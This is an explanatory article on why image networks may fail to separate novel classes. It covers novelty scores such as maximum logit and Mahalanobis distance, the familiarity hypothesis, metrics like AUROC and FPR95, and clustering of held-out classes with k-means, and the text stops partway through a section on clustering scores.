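# Why learned representations may fail to separate novel classes, and how their quality is measured

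## Known classes, novel classes and two kinds of separation

A deep network can classify images from the classes in its training labels almost perfectly and still mix up classes missing from those labels. Dyballa, Gerritz and Zucker (2024) report an example in *A separability-based approach to quantifying generalization*. Their network had 97% accuracy on the classes it had learned, but its internal vectors for five other classes formed clusters that scored only 0.26 for agreement with the true classes, where 1 is perfect agreement.

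A network's *known classes* are those with labelled examples in its training data, and its *novel classes* are those without. Papers also call known classes "seen", "old" or "closed-set", and novel ones "unseen", "new" or "unknown". The distinction matters in practice because a system in use may encounter novel classes. A wildlife camera, for example, may photograph animals that had no labelled examples in training. Novel classes also give some idea of how much a network has learned beyond what it needed to predict its labels. Almost all the experiments on the subject use images, so their results need separate tests before they are extended to text or sound.

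### From an image to a class score

A network processes its input in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, combines them using weights learned in training, and passes a new list to the next layer. The list a chosen layer outputs is the input's *feature vector* at that layer, and the *encoder* is the part of the network that produces it. In an image classifier, the encoder is usually everything except the last step, and its feature vector may hold several hundred numbers.

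The last step gives each known class a score, called a *logit*. As Tan, Zhang and colleagues write it in *CUBE* (2026), a paper on recognising insect species, the logit of class $c$ is

$$z_c = w_c \cdot h + b_c$$

where $h$ is the feature vector and $w_c$ and $b_c$ are weights and an offset that belong to the class. The *softmax* function then turns the logits into probabilities:

$$p(c \mid x) = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

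The softmax probabilities add up to 1 across the known classes. With two classes and logits of 1 and −1, softmax gives 0.88 and 0.12. Logits of 101 and 99 give the same result, because softmax depends only on the difference between the logits.

This arithmetic cannot give the answer "none of these". Bendale and Boult (2015) pointed out in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, an early attempt to fix the problem, that a network always has a most likely class, whatever the input. That class often gets a high probability even when the input belongs to none of the known classes. Before its developers added a rejection step, the mosquito classifier in *Advanced vision transformers and open-set learning for robust mosquito classification* labelled a bee as *Culex quinquefasciatus* with a score of 0.87 and a butterfly as *Aedes aegypti* with a score of 0.71.

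The information in the feature vector depends on how the network was trained. *Supervised* training uses labels. For each image $x$ with correct class $y$, it lowers the cross-entropy loss, $-\log p(y \mid x)$, which raises the probability the network assigns to the correct class. Any feature that distinguishes the known classes can help lower this loss.

*Contrastive* training compares images instead of naming them. It makes two altered copies of an image, for instance by cropping it in two ways, and pulls their vectors together while pushing them away from the vectors of other images. If $v_i$ and $v_i'$ are the vectors of the two copies, the loss is

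$$-\log \frac{\exp(v_i \cdot v_i' / \tau)}{\sum_{n \neq i} \exp(v_i \cdot v_n / \tau)}$$

where $\tau$ is a constant that sets how sharply the loss reacts to differences in similarity. A supervised version also pulls together different images that share a label.

*Self-supervised* training needs no human labels because it derives its targets from the images. Examples include the contrastive loss above and DINO, which trains one copy of a network to match a second copy's output for a different view of the same image. Researchers often combine these methods. In *Generalized Category Discovery*, Vaze, Han and colleagues (2022) further trained a DINO encoder with the contrastive loss on all their images and the supervised version on the labelled ones. They didn't add a classifier on top because they expected it to overfit the known classes.

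### Stags, polar bears and the two questions

Two questions about novel classes are easily confused. The first is whether a novel input can be separated from known inputs. *Novelty detection* addresses this by scoring how familiar each input looks. The second is whether several novel classes can be separated from one another. *Category discovery* depends on this because it groups unlabelled inputs into classes.

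An example from Dyballa and colleagues illustrates the difference between the two kinds of separation. A model is trained to distinguish stags from polar bears. In the training photographs, the stags stand among foliage and the polar bears on snow, so the model can get every label right from the background alone. It is then shown reindeer and grizzly bears. A model that also represents features such as antlers and claws can still use them when the background is no longer informative.

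Suppose the feature vector has just two numbers. The first is the background, from −1 for foliage to 1 for snow. The second is the body, from −1 for claws to 1 for antlers. The poorer encoder ignores the body and always puts 0 there, so its stags lie at (−1, 0) and its polar bears at (1, 0). The richer encoder puts stags at (−1, 1) and polar bears at (1, −1). Where the novel animals land depends on the encoder and also on where somebody photographed them:

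| Encoder and photographs | Reindeer | Grizzlies | Novel apart from known? | Reindeer apart from grizzlies? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poorer; both animals on bare rock | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | Yes | No |
| Poorer; reindeer on snow, grizzlies in foliage | (1, 0) | (−1, 0) | No | Yes |
| Poorer; both animals in both settings | (1, 0) and (−1, 0) | (1, 0) and (−1, 0) | No | No |
| Richer; reindeer on snow, grizzlies in foliage | (1, 1) | (−1, −1) | Yes | Yes |

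The first two rows matter most because each shows one kind of separation without the other. In the second row, the reindeer are perfectly separated from the grizzlies, but only because of the scenery, and each of the two classes coincides exactly with a known class.

The richer encoder does not separate every novel class either. It maps a reindeer among foliage to (−1, 1), the same point as the stags. The reindeer's antlers distinguish it from a grizzly but also make it look like a stag. This tension seems to be general. In their review *Open-world Machine Learning*, Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2024) observe that when novel classes resemble known ones, novel inputs are harder to reject but the novel classes are easier to discover, because more of what the network learned from the known classes carries over.

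Measured separation also depends on which layer of the network is examined. If the richer encoder is given a simple classifier, the stag logit could be the body number minus the background number, and the polar bear logit the reverse. A reindeer on snow, at (1, 1), and a grizzly in foliage, at (−1, −1), would then both get two logits of 0, which softmax turns into probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5. The two animals have identical logits even though their feature vectors are far apart.

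The shortcut in the stag example is plausible, but real networks will rarely be as simple as the poorer encoder. *SwordBench* (2026) describes CounterAnimal, an image collection that contains animals in unusual surroundings, such as polar bears on grass. Models of the CLIP family, which learn from images paired with captions, classify these photographs markedly worse than photographs of animals in their usual surroundings. The collection's creators concluded that the models probably rely partly on the background. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) weakens that reading by showing that a gap remained after researchers cut out each animal and placed it on plain grey, so the background cannot be the only cause.

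Real networks can separate known classes from one another without separating novel classes from them. In *Reducing Network Agnostophobia*, Dhamija, Günther and Boult (2018) used a small network whose last feature layer had only two numbers, so that they could plot it. They trained it on handwritten digits and then fed it characters from Devanagari, the script of Hindi. After ordinary softmax training, the characters overlapped heavily with the digits, and the network gave most of them a high probability of being some digit.

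Their remedy was a loss that uses Latin letters as examples of inputs to reject. It pulls the letters' feature vectors towards the origin and pushes the digits' vectors outwards. The origin is a sensible place for rejects because, in a classifier without offsets, a zero vector makes every logit 0 and so gives each of the ten digits a probability of 0.1. With this loss, the Devanagari characters, which were not in the training data, separated much more clearly from the digits. But the loss pulls all unfamiliar inputs towards the same point, and nothing in it keeps one unfamiliar character apart from another. This doesn't matter for rejection, which was the goal here, but it would be a serious defect for anyone who wanted to sort the characters afterwards.

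Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025), in *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*, found the two separations at different depths of a single network. They trained it on 100 classes of ImageNet, a large photograph collection, and tested it on eight other image datasets. Between the encoder and the final classifier sat an extra block of layers, the projector. Two measurements, averaged over the eight datasets, ranked the two places in opposite order:

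- To see how well each place told the outside classes apart, the researchers fitted a new classifier, with labels, to its feature vectors. It made 41.85% errors on the encoder's vectors and 66.36% on the projector's.
- For novelty detection they set the threshold so that 95% of known images passed. At the encoder 87.62% of the outside images passed too, against 65.10% at the projector.

Harun and colleagues designed the encoder and projector to behave differently, so these numbers are weak evidence of how large the gap is in an ordinary network. Even the better detection figure is poor, but no single layer of this network was best for both kinds of separation.

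### Three tasks, and a case with moths

These questions arise in three standard tasks, which differ in what the training data contain and in what the model should do with a novel input.

In *open-set recognition*, a model is trained on labelled images of known classes. At test time it must name the class of each input from a known class and reject all other inputs. The survey *Category Discovery* (He, Liu and Han, 2025) notes that open-set recognition does not group the inputs it rejects, and *Novel Class Discovery* (2023) makes the same point about novelty detection. Both tasks therefore require only the separation of novel classes from known ones. *Out-of-distribution detection* is a broader term that can also cover inputs that differ from the training data in some way other than their class.

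*Novel class discovery* adds a set of unlabelled images and assumes that all of them belong to novel classes, so the label sets of the labelled and unlabelled data do not overlap ($Y_L \cap Y_U = \emptyset$). The system therefore only has to separate the novel classes from one another. The labelled images are still useful because they indicate what counts as a class. Zhu and colleagues remark that without them, there is no basis for deciding whether a red flower belongs with a red car or with a yellow flower.

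*Generalized category discovery* drops the assumption that everything unlabelled is novel and lets the unlabelled set mix known and novel classes, so that $Y_L \subset Y_U$. Vaze and colleagues, who introduced the task under this name, compare it to an infant in a car who has heard the words for dogs and cars and now also sees cats and bicycles. *Semantic Mismapping in Generalized Category Discovery* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) splits the task into two objectives, recognising the old categories and discovering the new ones, and a system needs both kinds of separation to do both well.

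In the two discovery tasks, the network may train on images of novel classes but never gets their labels, so a "novel" class can be one the network has already seen. Pretraining makes the term even less clear. The networks that Dyballa and colleagues tested had already learned the 1,000 classes of ImageNet-1k, so the researchers looked outside that list for novel classes and chose five kinds of flower, including orchids, although the list does contain one orchid, the yellow lady's slipper. Biologists use "novel" more strictly. Chiranjeevi, Zaremehrjerdi and colleagues (2025) warn in *TerraIncognita*, a test of species identification, that their "novel" insects are new to the model and that an entomologist might well recognise some of them.

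This problem has clear practical importance in species identification. In *Open-Insect*, Chen, Lang and colleagues (2025) assembled a benchmark of moth photographs and gave three reasons why a species classifier will encounter species it does not know. First, by one estimate, 86% of land species have no scientific description. Second, many described species have no usable data. Only 65% of the more than 2 million described species have any record in the main public biodiversity database. Third, developers often train a model on a regional checklist, which omits species from elsewhere, including any that arrive in the region. The Central American part of the benchmark has 636 known moth species and 1,724 novel ones from the same region and its surroundings.

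Tan and colleagues argue that the hardest of these moths to recognize as unknown typically resemble a few particular known species, and that a classifier may assign them to one of those species with high confidence. *From Numerical Taxonomy to Classifier Modeling* found the same pattern in cicadas, using measured body characters rather than a deep network. When the researchers left one species at a time out of their reference library, three of the omitted species stood out clearly as novel, but the classifier usually assigned two others to species still in the library. Whether a system detects an unknown species therefore depends on which other species the library contains.

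Detection of unknown species on the moth benchmark is now fairly good. When trained with extra species, the system of Tan and colleagues ranks a random known moth as more familiar than a random local unknown about 96% of the time. Chen and colleagues also collected 197 photographs on Barro Colorado Island in Panama, covering 133 species outside the known list, of which 59 probably have no scientific description yet. A system that rejected all 197 photographs would fully succeed at open-set recognition, but its output would not show how many species they covered.

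## Telling novel inputs from known ones

A novelty detector gives each input $x$ a numerical score $s(x)$ and compares it with a threshold $\theta$. The score should be high for inputs from known classes and low for all others. The detector accepts an input as known if $s(x) \geq \theta$ and otherwise rejects it as novel. Raising $\theta$ catches more novel inputs but also rejects more known ones.

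### Three ways to score familiarity

The simplest score in common use is the *maximum softmax probability*, the probability that the network assigns to its top class:

$$s_{\text{MSP}}(x) = \max_c \, p(c \mid x)$$

The *maximum logit* leaves out the softmax step:

$$s_{\text{ML}}(x) = \max_c \, z_c$$

The maximum softmax probability and the maximum logit can disagree because softmax depends only on the differences between logits, not their overall level. Logits of 5 and 3 give the same maximum softmax probability as logits of −1 and −3, but the maximum logits are 5 and −1. If unfamiliar inputs tend to lower all the logits together, the drop will show only in the maximum logit.

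A third score, based on *Mahalanobis distance*, bypasses the logits and uses the feature vector $h$. From the training images, one computes the mean vector $\mu_c$ of each known class and a single covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which describes how far the vectors typically scatter around their class means in each direction. The score is the squared distance to the nearest mean, with a minus sign so that higher still means more familiar:

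$$s_{\text{Maha}}(x) = -\min_c \, (h - \mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h - \mu_c)$$

The factor $\Sigma^{-1}$ gives less weight to differences along directions in which known images vary a lot. If they typically scatter by 10 units horizontally and by 1 vertically, a horizontal gap of 10 counts the same as a vertical gap of 1. Using the same matrix for every class assumes all known classes scatter in the same way.

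### Why a high AUROC can still mean many errors

Researchers usually summarise a detector by its *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It equals the probability that a random known input gets a higher familiarity score than a random novel one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. AUROC involves no threshold, but a working system needs one. The *false positive rate at 95% true positives*, or FPR95, is the share of novel inputs that pass as known when the threshold is set so that 95% of known inputs pass.

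Two detectors can have the same AUROC but very different FPR95. Suppose a test contains 100 known and 100 novel images. One detector gives 90 of the known images a score of 10 and the other 10 a score of 3. It gives 40 of the novel images a score of 5 and the other 60 a score of 1. Its AUROC is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.96. To accept at least 95 of the known images as known, its threshold can be no higher than 3, so it also accepts 40 of the novel images, and its FPR95 is 40%. Another detector might give every known image a score of 10, four novel images a score of 12 and the other 96 a score of 1. Its AUROC is also 0.96, but its FPR95 is 4%.

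The consequences get worse when most inputs are novel. If 900 of 1,000 inputs belong to novel classes, the detector with the 40% error rate accepts all 100 known inputs and 360 novel ones, so most of the inputs it accepts are novel.

The digit classifier of Dhamija and colleagues shows how steeply recognition of known inputs can drop as the limit on accepting novel ones tightens. With ordinary softmax training, the network could accept and correctly name 90% of the digits if it was allowed to accept 10% of the Devanagari characters. At a limit of 1%, the share of digits fell to 8%, and at 0.1% it fell to zero. With the loss that pulls unfamiliar inputs towards the origin, the three figures were 98%, 97% and 91%.

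A small gain in AUROC can also accompany a large gain at a particular threshold. In *RSAJEV* (2026), which describes a classifier for remote-sensing images, replacing cosine similarity (which compares only the directions of vectors) with Mahalanobis distance raised the AUROC by 3.2 points and cut the FPR95 by 13.6 points. In *COSTARR* (2025), Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues call AUROC generally incoherent for comparing algorithms. For their main measure, they set the threshold on one collection of outside images and test it on others, which is closer to what someone deploying a detector would have to do.

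### The familiarity hypothesis

Detecting novelty from a classifier's outputs works fairly well, which is a little surprising. In a conference talk, *A Representation Analysis of Image Anomaly Detection*, Dietterich (2021) said that the approach "should not work", because a classifier should discard everything about an image that doesn't help with classification. But a 2021 study led by Vaze found that the maximum logit of a well-trained classifier detected novelty as well as methods designed for it, and that its performance tended to improve along with accuracy on the known classes.

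Dietterich and Guyer (2022) proposed in *The Familiarity Hypothesis* that the maximum logit works mainly because novel objects lack familiar features, and that the presence of something new contributes little.

Their argument starts from the logit as a weighted sum of features. Each feature detects some pattern, and its value is near zero when the pattern is absent. Suppose the stag logit has a weight of 2 for antlers and 1 for hooves, and a clear photograph of a stag sets these features to 3 and 2. The logit is then 2 × 3 + 1 × 2 = 8. A horse has hooves but no antlers, so its stag logit is only 2, and a threshold of 5 correctly rejects it. The horse is rejected only because it lacks antlers. Its mane has no effect on the logit, because a network trained on stags and polar bears does not need to learn a feature for manes.

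If this is right, novel inputs should activate fewer features and so have shorter feature vectors, and they often do. In the digit network of Dhamija and colleagues, the average length was 94.9 for digits and 32.3 for Devanagari characters. Dietterich and Guyer trained a network on six of the ten classes in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, and counted the features with a value above 1. Images from the six known classes had about 10 on average, and images from the other four had about 6. A two-dimensional plot of the vectors showed that training had pulled the known classes outwards into six clusters, while the novel images mostly stayed near the centre. Plots like this distort distances, so the count of active features is better evidence.

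### Blurring the object out

Duller backgrounds in novel images could also explain why fewer features are active. Dietterich and Guyer therefore tested whether the missing activity came from the object. They used PASCAL VOC, a set of photographs with object outlines marked, and treated eight classes as known (including dogs, trains and boats) and seven as novel (including cats, buses and sofas). They heavily blurred each object and left the background unchanged.

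A feature whose value falls when the object is blurred is a *presence* feature, because it responds to something in the object. A feature whose value rises is an *absence* feature. A network can build one by subtracting a pattern's activation from a constant. The effect on a class's logit then depends on whether the class gives the feature a positive or a negative weight:

| Feature type | Value when the object is blurred | Weight for the class | Class logit when the object is blurred |
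|---|---|---|---|
| Positive presence | Falls | Positive | Falls |
| Negative absence | Rises | Negative | Falls |
| Negative presence | Falls | Negative | Rises |
| Positive absence | Rises | Positive | Rises |

If the familiarity hypothesis is right, a novel object should affect the network much as a blur does, lowering the logit mostly through positive presence and negative absence features. If networks instead detected novelty by reacting to new things, negative presence features should activate and lower the logit.

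One analysis took each novel image's top class and measured how far each feature's contribution to that class's logit fell below the average for known images of the class. In the image with the lowest maximum logit, positive presence features accounted for a shortfall of 6.23, negative absence features for 1.11, negative presence features for 0.13, and positive absence features for 0.05. Across all 857 novel images, positive presence features explained nearly all the variation in how novel an image looked. The detector missed the images that looked least novel because they had many familiar features, with positive presence features more active than in the average known image.

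This is good evidence that familiar features matter, but weaker evidence that unfamiliar activity doesn't matter. Dietterich and Guyer sorted the features by how they respond to known objects. A feature that is inactive for dogs but strongly active for some novel object would count as neutral for the dog class, so the four sums would omit it. The blur also preserves the object's outline, so a feature that responds only to outlines could be put in the wrong group.

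### Three predictions

Dietterich and Guyer also derived three predictions from the hypothesis. One was that the maximum logit should beat Mahalanobis distance. The logit of a class draws on the features that matter for that class, whereas Mahalanobis distance applies the same weighting to every class and lets irrelevant features add noise. The AUROC results strongly agreed:

| Dataset (known / novel classes) | Maximum logit | Maximum softmax | Mahalanobis |
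|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (6 / 4) | 0.883 | 0.878 | 0.597 |
| CIFAR-100 (10 / 10) | 0.757 | 0.726 | 0.540 |
| ImageNette (6 / 4) | 0.814 | 0.784 | 0.454 |
| ImageNet, easy novel classes (1,000 / 1,000) | 0.818 | 0.785 | 0.635 |
| ImageNet, hard novel classes (1,000 / 1,000) | 0.732 | 0.718 | 0.515 |

On ImageNette, a ten-class selection from ImageNet, Mahalanobis distance did slightly worse than chance.

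Another prediction was that extra labelled classes should help, even if the detector ignores them when scoring, because they force the network to learn more informative features. Dietterich and Guyer chose 10 of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100 as known and 10 as novel. They trained one network on the known classes alone and another on the known classes plus the remaining 80. For both networks, they scored novelty by the largest logit among the 10 known classes. The extra classes raised the AUROC from 0.757 to 0.886. Many features also became more specialised. Five were active on at most 2% of known images, whereas every feature in the network trained without the extra classes was active on at least 20%.

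The result is useful in practice, but it doesn't favor the familiarity hypothesis over other explanations, because better features should help under almost any of them. The second network was also trained on nine times as many classes, and CIFAR-100 contains groups of closely related classes, so some of the 80 probably resembled the novel ones.

The remaining prediction was that hiding a known object should make it look novel.

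### Hidden objects, crowded pictures and look-alikes

A stag whose antlers are hidden behind a tree has a stag logit of 2, the same as the horse, so the threshold of 5 rejects it. Dietterich and Guyer tested this with their blurred photographs, treating the blur as an extreme form of occlusion. The AUROC for separating known from novel objects fell from 0.671 with all the objects intact to 0.540 with the known ones blurred. The AUROC was already low before blurring, which left little room for a larger drop.

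A photograph of a stag next to a bicycle causes the opposite error. The stag produces its usual logit of 8, so the image passes as known and the bicycle goes unnoticed. Dietterich and Guyer raised this case but did not test it, having removed all photographs with more than one object from their data. They suggested locating each object and then scoring it separately.

Scores based on the logits can also mistake pictures of several *known* objects for novel ones. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) tested such scores on ImageNet photographs that human annotators had given more than one label. The scores barely separated these photographs from images of outside classes, with an AUROC of around 0.6. The network is often unsure which label to give such a picture, and the scores use uncertainty as a sign of novelty. A network can also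 be sure of a label for an image that belongs to none of its classes. The scores did about as well as chance on images of striped textures, which belong to no ImageNet class.

The hardest case for a familiarity detector is a novel object with familiar features. A reindeer, for example, can get the same logit of 8 as a stag. The resemblance can also be less obvious to a person. Perera and Patel (2019), in *Deep Transfer Learning for Multiple Class Novelty Detection*, trained a network on 128 kinds of object, including calculators, and gave it a picture of playing cards. The cards activated many of the same features as a calculator and received a high calculator score.

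Lang, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *From Coarse to Fine-Grained Open-Set Recognition*, called this problem the "familiarity trap" and measured how it depends on biological relatedness. They trained networks from scratch on 745 bird species and tested them on novel species at seven distances in the tree of life, from birds in the same genus as a known bird to plants and fungi. They did the same with 1,501 insect species. For novel species from a known genus, the maximum logit had an AUROC of only 0.680 for birds and 0.753 for insects. It did much better on distant organisms, except that plants and fungi were harder to reject than the next most distant group. This may be because plants often appear in the background of wildlife photographs and had become familiar, which would fit the hypothesis.

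The best novelty score also depended on how closely the new organism was related to the known ones. The maximum logit worked best for close relatives and across most of the range. For the most distant organisms, disagreement among several networks trained from different random starting points worked better.

Lang and colleagues tried discouraging features that whole groups of species share. They attached extra classifiers for genus, family and higher ranks, and reversed the training signal from these classifiers to the encoder, so that the encoder learned to make the ranks hard to predict. The AUROC for the closest relatives rose to 0.699 for birds and 0.766 for insects, but detection of distant organisms got worse. It is not clear that discouraging shared features caused the gain, because training that encouraged the encoder to represent the ranks raised the AUROC almost as much, to 0.693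 and 0.766. The reversed version did have a clearer lead for birds in the area under the precision-recall curve.

### What has changed since 2022

Later results have not supported the prediction about Mahalanobis distance. *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) compared scores on 44 publicly available ImageNet classifiers and five collections of outside images. The average FPR95 was 52.7% for the maximum softmax probability, 49.0% for the maximum logit and 42.5% for Mahalanobis distance. Dividing every feature vector by its length before computing the Mahalanobis distance reduced its average FPR95 to 34.9%.

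The researchers traced the trouble with plain Mahalanobis distance to the length of the vectors. In one model they examined closely, images with short vectors got a small Mahalanobis distance whether they were known or novel. Many novel images had short vectors, so the method mistook them for known ones. Artificially lengthening the vectors of novel images improved detection, and shortening them made it worse. Weak activation therefore makes novel inputs easier to detect with the maximum logit but harder to detect with Mahalanobis distance.

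This suggests a different reason for the poor Mahalanobis results of 2022. Dietterich and Guyer blamed weighting features the same way for every class, but the length-corrected version does this too, and on average it beats the maximum logit. It also discards vector length, so it cannot be detecting an overall drop in activity. The familiarity hypothesis may still explain the maximum logit, but the corrected version's success shows that the hypothesis is a poor guide to which detector will work best. Müller and Hein did not repeat the six-class CIFAR-10 experiment, so it is unknown how much of the gap between 0.597 and 0.883 the correction would close.

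The newer tests are also easier in one respect, because many of the 44 models had learned from a much larger image collection before their ImageNet training, and that collection may have included some of the "novel" test classes. Lang and colleagues trained from scratch to avoid this. For novel classes that closely resemble known ones, the maximum logit also performs better than the averages suggest. On the test set with the most similar classes, plain Mahalanobis distance did worse than the maximum logit in all three models for which Müller and Hein reported results by test set, in one case with an FPR95 of 81.4% against 52.6%. The length-corrected version did better than the maximum logit in two of the three.

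*RSAJEV* reports results consistent with Müller and Hein's averages. In one test, on a model trained on 14 classes of remote-sensing scenes, the classifier's confidence in its answers had an AUROC of 0.76, and scores based on distances between feature vectors had higher AUROCs.

Rabinowitz and colleagues challenge the hypothesis more directly. They accept that logit-based scores detect missing familiarity, but argue that the feature vector also contains unfamiliar activity, which the logit suppresses. Each class gives small weights to the many features that matter only for other classes. If a novel object activates an odd combination of those features, the logit barely changes. They call this the *attenuation hypothesis*.

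Their detector, COSTARR, restores the activity. For the top class $m$, it joins the feature vector $h$ to the list of products $w_{m,j} h_j$ of each feature with its weight. It then computes how closely the joint list matches the average list for known images of that class, and multiplies the result by a rescaled maximum logit. An object with all the features of the class and a number of wrong ones now gets a lower score. For one ImageNet class, the average logits were close, at 8.96 for known images and 8.14 for the novel images that the network most confidently put in that class. The average COSTARR scores were 0.65 and 0.37.

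The method beat the maximum logit on all five networks tested, but the ablations give the attenuation hypothesis only mixed support. They used a score from 0 to 1 that rewards both naming known images correctly and rejecting novel ones. On an older network, ResNet-50, a detector using only the weighted products scored 0.365 on a carefully cleaned set of novel images, and one using only the raw features scored 0.681, so the weighting did seem to obscure important information. On a newer network, Hiera, the figures were 0.807 and 0.809, so the weighting made almost no difference. The maximum logit scored 0.706. Hiera seems to have lost most of the information when it added the products into a single logit, which can be the same for a typical stag and for a strange mixture of parts.

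Short vectors are also an unreliable sign of novelty. An earlier detector, PostMax, relies on novel images having longer vectors than known ones, and it works well on several large networks. Rabinowitz and colleagues conclude that novel images don't consistently have shorter or longer vectors.

### Can a network learn more than familiarity?

Dietterich and Guyer thought detection by familiarity was probably an inherent result of learning from data without the novel classes. They compared it to a 1970 experiment in which kittens grew up seeing only vertical or only horizontal lines. The cats were later almost blind to lines in the other direction.

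Li and colleagues argue more forcefully for the same conclusion. They trained a network to classify images of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, which it did with 95% accuracy, and then gave it images of dogs. Training had not rewarded features that separate dogs from cats. The feature vectors of dogs almost completely overlapped those of cats, an example of feature collapse, and Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.537. No score computed from feature vectors can separate known and novel inputs whose vectors coincide.

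But networks trained only on known classes often retain more information than the usual scores use. Dietterich reported an experiment in which researchers trained a network on six CIFAR-10 classes. The maximum logit separated these from the other four classes with an AUROC of 0.776. A random forest trained on the same feature vectors, with labels marking which were novel, reached 0.905. When the researchers trained the network itself on all ten classes and repeated the procedure, the AUROC was 0.987. The total gap was therefore 0.211. Information that the vectors contained but the maximum logit missed accounted for 0.129 of it, and information missing from the vectors accounted for the other 0.082. With 80 known and 20 novel classes from CIFAR-100, the three AUROCs were 0.717, 0.789 and 0.809.

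But the random forest needed labelled examples of the novel classes, which a real detector doesn't have. Li and colleagues ran into the same obstacle with Mahalanobis distance. When they used the novel images to choose the most useful directions in the feature space, the AUROC rose by more than 10 points on average, but the directions that worked best for one collection of novel images made detection worse for others. The features often contain the information needed to separate novel images from known ones, but no one can know in advance which directions to use.

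One response is to train on classes from outside the task. Perera and Patel trained one network on the known classes and on a large, varied reference collection, so that it learned features for objects in neither the known nor the novel classes. They call these features "globally negative filters" because they count as evidence against every known class. With them, the playing cards activated features unrelated to calculators, and all the known classes received low scores. Unlike methods that detect novelty from missing features, this one responds to features that are present, but it works only if novel objects happen to activate features learned from the reference collection.

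How well a network learns to reject novel inputs depends heavily on which outside examples it is trained with. Dhamija and colleagues found that a digit network trained to reject letters also rejected photographs, but one trained to reject photographs did not learn to reject letters. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". It correctly put bottles and cans in the third category but often failed with hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines. In another of their experiments, training a network to be uncertain about outside examples also cut its accuracy on altered images of the *known* classes by more than 10%.

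Another response is to make the network keep information that the labels don't require. Dietterich reported that a network trained both to classify images and to reconstruct them pixel by pixel detected novel classes better than an ordinary classifier. The reported gain may be too high, though, because the researchers used labelled test data to choose the balance between the two goals. Dietterich and Guyer later proposed training a general detector of "interesting" regions in an image. A region that clearly contains an object but activates few learned features would then be flagged as possibly novel. This method would still rely on the absence of familiar features, but it could find a novel object beside a familiar one, such as the bicycle next to the stag.

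Larger networks and more varied training images also help, but slowly. Li and colleagues tested models up to the largest version of DINOv2, which learned from a huge set of unlabelled images. They trained a linear classifier on its labelled feature vectors to tell ImageNet images from similar images outside ImageNet's classes. The classifier's AUROC on new images was more than 5 points below perfect. A more flexible classifier might have done better, as the random forest did for Dietterich. The best of the six standard scores they tried without labelled novel images did clearly worse than the linear classifier.

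Nearly all of this evidence comes from images, but Li and colleagues ran one test on text, using a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. A threshold that accepted 95% of familiar sentence pairs also accepted more than 90% of the pairs from two other datasets. Those datasets differ from the training data in source or task and were not held-out classes, so the test provides little evidence of how well text models separate novel classes from known ones.

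## Clustering novel classes and scoring the clusters

A detector can reject every novel image without separating the novel classes from one another. To test whether an encoder separates them, researchers hold some classes out of training, then encode images from those classes with the trained encoder. A clustering algorithm groups the resulting feature vectors without using labels, and the researchers compare the clusters with the true classes.

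### From held-out cars to 26 datasets

The test became routine in *metric learning*, which trains a network so that the distance between two feature vectors reflects how alike the images are. *No Fuss Distance Metric Learning using Proxies* (Movshovitz-Attias, Toshev and colleagues, 2017) followed the established protocol of training on half the classes in a collection and clustering images from the other half. It used collections of 196 car models, 200 bird species and 22,634 products sold on eBay. The held-out classes were somewhat familiar, because the networks had first learned to classify ImageNet, which also contains cars and birds.

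Hsu, Lv and Kira (2016), in *Deep Image Category Discovery using a Transferred Similarity Function*, trained one network to judge whether two labelled images belonged to the same class, then used its judgements to train a second network to sort unlabelled images of other classes. After learning similarity from handwritten characters in many alphabets, the system sorted handwritten digits with 99% accuracy. But the second network was trained on the novel images, so this accuracy reflects the whole system and is weak evidence of how the first network represented them.

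A stricter test keeps the encoder fixed. In *An Empirical Study into Clustering of Unseen Datasets with Self-Supervised Encoders*, Lowe, Haurum and colleagues (2024) took encoders trained only on ImageNet and clustered their feature vectors for 26 datasets, from bird species to tumour tissue. They chose all clustering settings on ImageNet and did not adjust them afterwards. They left out DINOv2 because its training images overlap with the usual test collections.

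### How k-means works

The usual clustering algorithm is *k-means*. It divides the vectors into $k$ clusters, where the user chooses $k$, and looks for centres $\mu_1, \dots, \mu_k$ that make this total small:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} \min_j \lVert h_i - \mu_j \rVert^2$$

This is the squared distance from each feature vector $h_i$ to its nearest centre, added up over all $N$ images. The algorithm has four steps:

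1. Pick $k$ starting centres, usually from among the vectors themselves.
2. Assign every vector to its nearest centre.
3. Move each centre to the mean of the vectors assigned to it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no vector changes cluster.

Suppose the vectors are the single numbers 0, 1, 5 and 6, and the starting centres are 0 and 1. At first only 0 belongs to the first centre. The other three numbers belong to the second, which moves to their mean, 4. Now 1 is closer to 0 than to 4, so it switches to the first centre. The centres move to 0.5 and 5.5, and nothing changes after that.

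Neither step of k-means can increase the total squared distance between the feature vectors and their cluster centers, so the algorithm always stops, but a poor choice of starting centers can lead to a poor grouping. K-means works best when each class forms a compact, roughly round cloud. It may cut a long, curved class into pieces even if a classifier trained with labels could separate that class easily. A low clustering score therefore doesn't prove that the feature vectors lack the information needed to separate the classes.

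In the tests of Lowe and colleagues, the choice of algorithm mattered less than one might expect. Across datasets and encoders, the scores from any two algorithms had a correlation of at least 0.93. HDBSCAN differed from the others because it leaves images in sparse regions unclustered. With one supervised encoder, it clustered only 51% of the images in a collection of North American birds. Its score was 0.28 with the unclustered images counted as a cluster of their own and 0.54 with them left out, so a paper that scores only the clustered images can make the features look much better than they are.

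### Four scores

Let $n_{ij}$ be the number of images of true class $i$ in cluster $j$. Class $i$ has $a_i$ images, cluster $j$ has $b_j$, and there are $N$ in total. All four common scores depend only on these counts.

*Clustering accuracy* (ACC) pairs clusters with classes one to one, in whichever way makes the most images correct:

$$\text{ACC} = \frac{1}{N} \max_{\pi} \sum_i n_{i,\pi(i)}$$

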